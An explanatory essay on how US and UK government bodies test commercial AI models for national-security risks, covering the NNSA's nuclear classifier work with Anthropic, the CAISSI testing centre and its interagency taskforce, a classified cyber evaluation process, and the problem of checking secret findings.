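The analogy with nuclear security works better for protecting model weights than for misuse, because no single scale, such as RAND's five levels, can rank the people who might misuse a model. A nuclear operator also guards one site whose layout it knows, whereas a developer doesn't control the hospital or bank that an attacker will choose. A regulator would therefore need several reference attackers for misuse, and would have to update them often because companies would soon learn to pass a fixed test.

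### Government testing of AI models

Several governments now let people with security clearances test commercial AI models, which could give civilian evaluators some of the intelligence they lack. Most of the US arrangements changed during 2026.

#### The nuclear agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. The case for government help is unusually strong for nuclear weapons because the law keeps much of the important knowledge secret, so a private company can't simply hire someone to write the correct answers for a test.

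Anthropic explained in August 2025 how the two sides had worked around this. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear matters was dangerous, in a form that it could share with Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The company reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

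This is a clever way to share the experts' judgement without revealing the weapon designs it is based on, and it could work in other fields. But outsiders can't tell whether the list is good. The accuracy figure doesn't test the threat model either, because a filter can match the agency's list perfectly and still miss a danger that the agency left off it.

Relations between Anthropic and the government have since deteriorated. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen restrictions on autonomous weapons, and that officials outlined a six-month phase-out of its tools. The dispute was about the government's use of Claude, not its testing, and Anthropic renegotiated a separate testing agreement with the Commerce Department. The nuclear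 work may well have continued, but its status in late 2026 is unclear.

#### The testing centre and its interagency group

The civilian office in charge of testing, now called CAISSI, has run a wider partnership since November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The founding members included:

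- the Department of Defense, with its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks
- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

The members agreed to develop tests and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming exercises together. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The group's formal makeup is close to the mixed team that Frontier Design recommends, in which laboratory scientists work beside people who track real adversaries. NIST has not published how the agencies divide the work or how often an operator has changed a threat model.

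In the same month, NIST (2026) announced new agreements with AI companies that allow testing in classified environments. Developers also frequently give the centre versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Testers can therefore see what a model can do without its refusals and compare its answers with classified information, both of which independent researchers struggle to do. According to Tom's Hardware, the centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then, although Congress had not given it permanent legal standing.

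A month later, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally.

The pause had not ended by November. Two unnamed former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The centre still had no permanent leader. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute its findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money.

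The centre still publishes some work on methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre and released in October. Scale tested about 30 models, which were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers can't train models on it. Its research lead said the company wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model, but a benchmark without novices can measure only how well the models answer questions.

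On 24 November the centre also requested comments by 22 February on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that a presidential order in September directed agencies to use the term in place of AI.) Outsiders can therefore comment on the centre's proposed methods for measuring uplift, but they can't see its results for particular models.

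#### The classified cyber process

The executive order that led to the publication halt, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026), also created a second route by instructing several agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Companies can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a compulsory licence.

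The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. It had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The order's process is much closer to military planning than earlier civilian evaluations were. The head of an intelligence agency uses classified tests to decide which models are covered. But the order directs the agencies to assess "advanced cyber capabilities", which describes the AI model, not the attacker. Whether the classified process includes attacker profiles is secret. Without them, the NSA could measure a model's hacking ability accurately and still not know whether the model would help a lone criminal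 more than a foreign intelligence service.

#### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is a civilian body with close links to the security agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites its partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to let the institute test its models.

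The British institute has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart according to Transformer, and about eight times according to the Associated Press. They may have used different budget years. Transformer also found that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American centre. This is some evidence that close ties to intelligence agencies don't necessarily prevent publication. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the two offices, because the American one may have found problems that it couldn't publish.

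Good evaluation findings also do not guarantee influence over government decisions. Transformer reports that the American centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the US government used export controls to force the model offline, and that the centre's evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision.

### Findings that outsiders cannot check

Cleared staff can correct errors that public sources would not reveal. An intelligence officer may know that several groups tried the same route and gave up at the same step, which would settle a years-long argument among civilian experts about bottlenecks. The officer may also know that a scenario popular with evaluators has never interested any real group. Even brief advice of this kind could save a developer months of testing.

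But people with access to secrets can still be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies concluded that the country had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. A presidential commission found in 2005 that nearly all the agencies' information about them had come from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Some officials had doubted him. Outside scientists could have questioned the technical claims, but they could not see the evidence behind them.

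The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects that the executive order has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or those run by MITRE, as independent assessors. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their money comes from the government rather than from AI companies. But the funding often comes from the same agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be better placed to find technical errors than to tell a sponsor that it had chosen the wrong attacker.

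The case for secrecy is also weaker in cybersecurity than in nuclear weapon design. Few people outside government could check a judgement about nuclear weapon design even if they saw it. In cybersecurity, private companies investigate many of the intrusions and employ many of the best specialists, so a classified process excludes people who could improve it. The NSA has good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, since developers could train on them and some may involve unpatched flaws. Those reasons don't apply to the type of attacker and budget the testers assumed, or to the background of the people who judged the results.

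An agency could also publish evidence of its reliability without revealing secrets. It could give its evaluators the same model twice under different names, or slip in an old model whose abilities are well known, and report how often their verdicts were consistent and correct. This would expose careless testing but not a mistaken threat model.

Some outside checking may come through the companies instead. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz (December 2026), the companies in the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent oversight board to meet by 31 January 2027. An auditor with access to a company's internal documents could ask who wrote its threat model and whether any operator disagreed, but would need a security clearance to examine the NSA's threshold.
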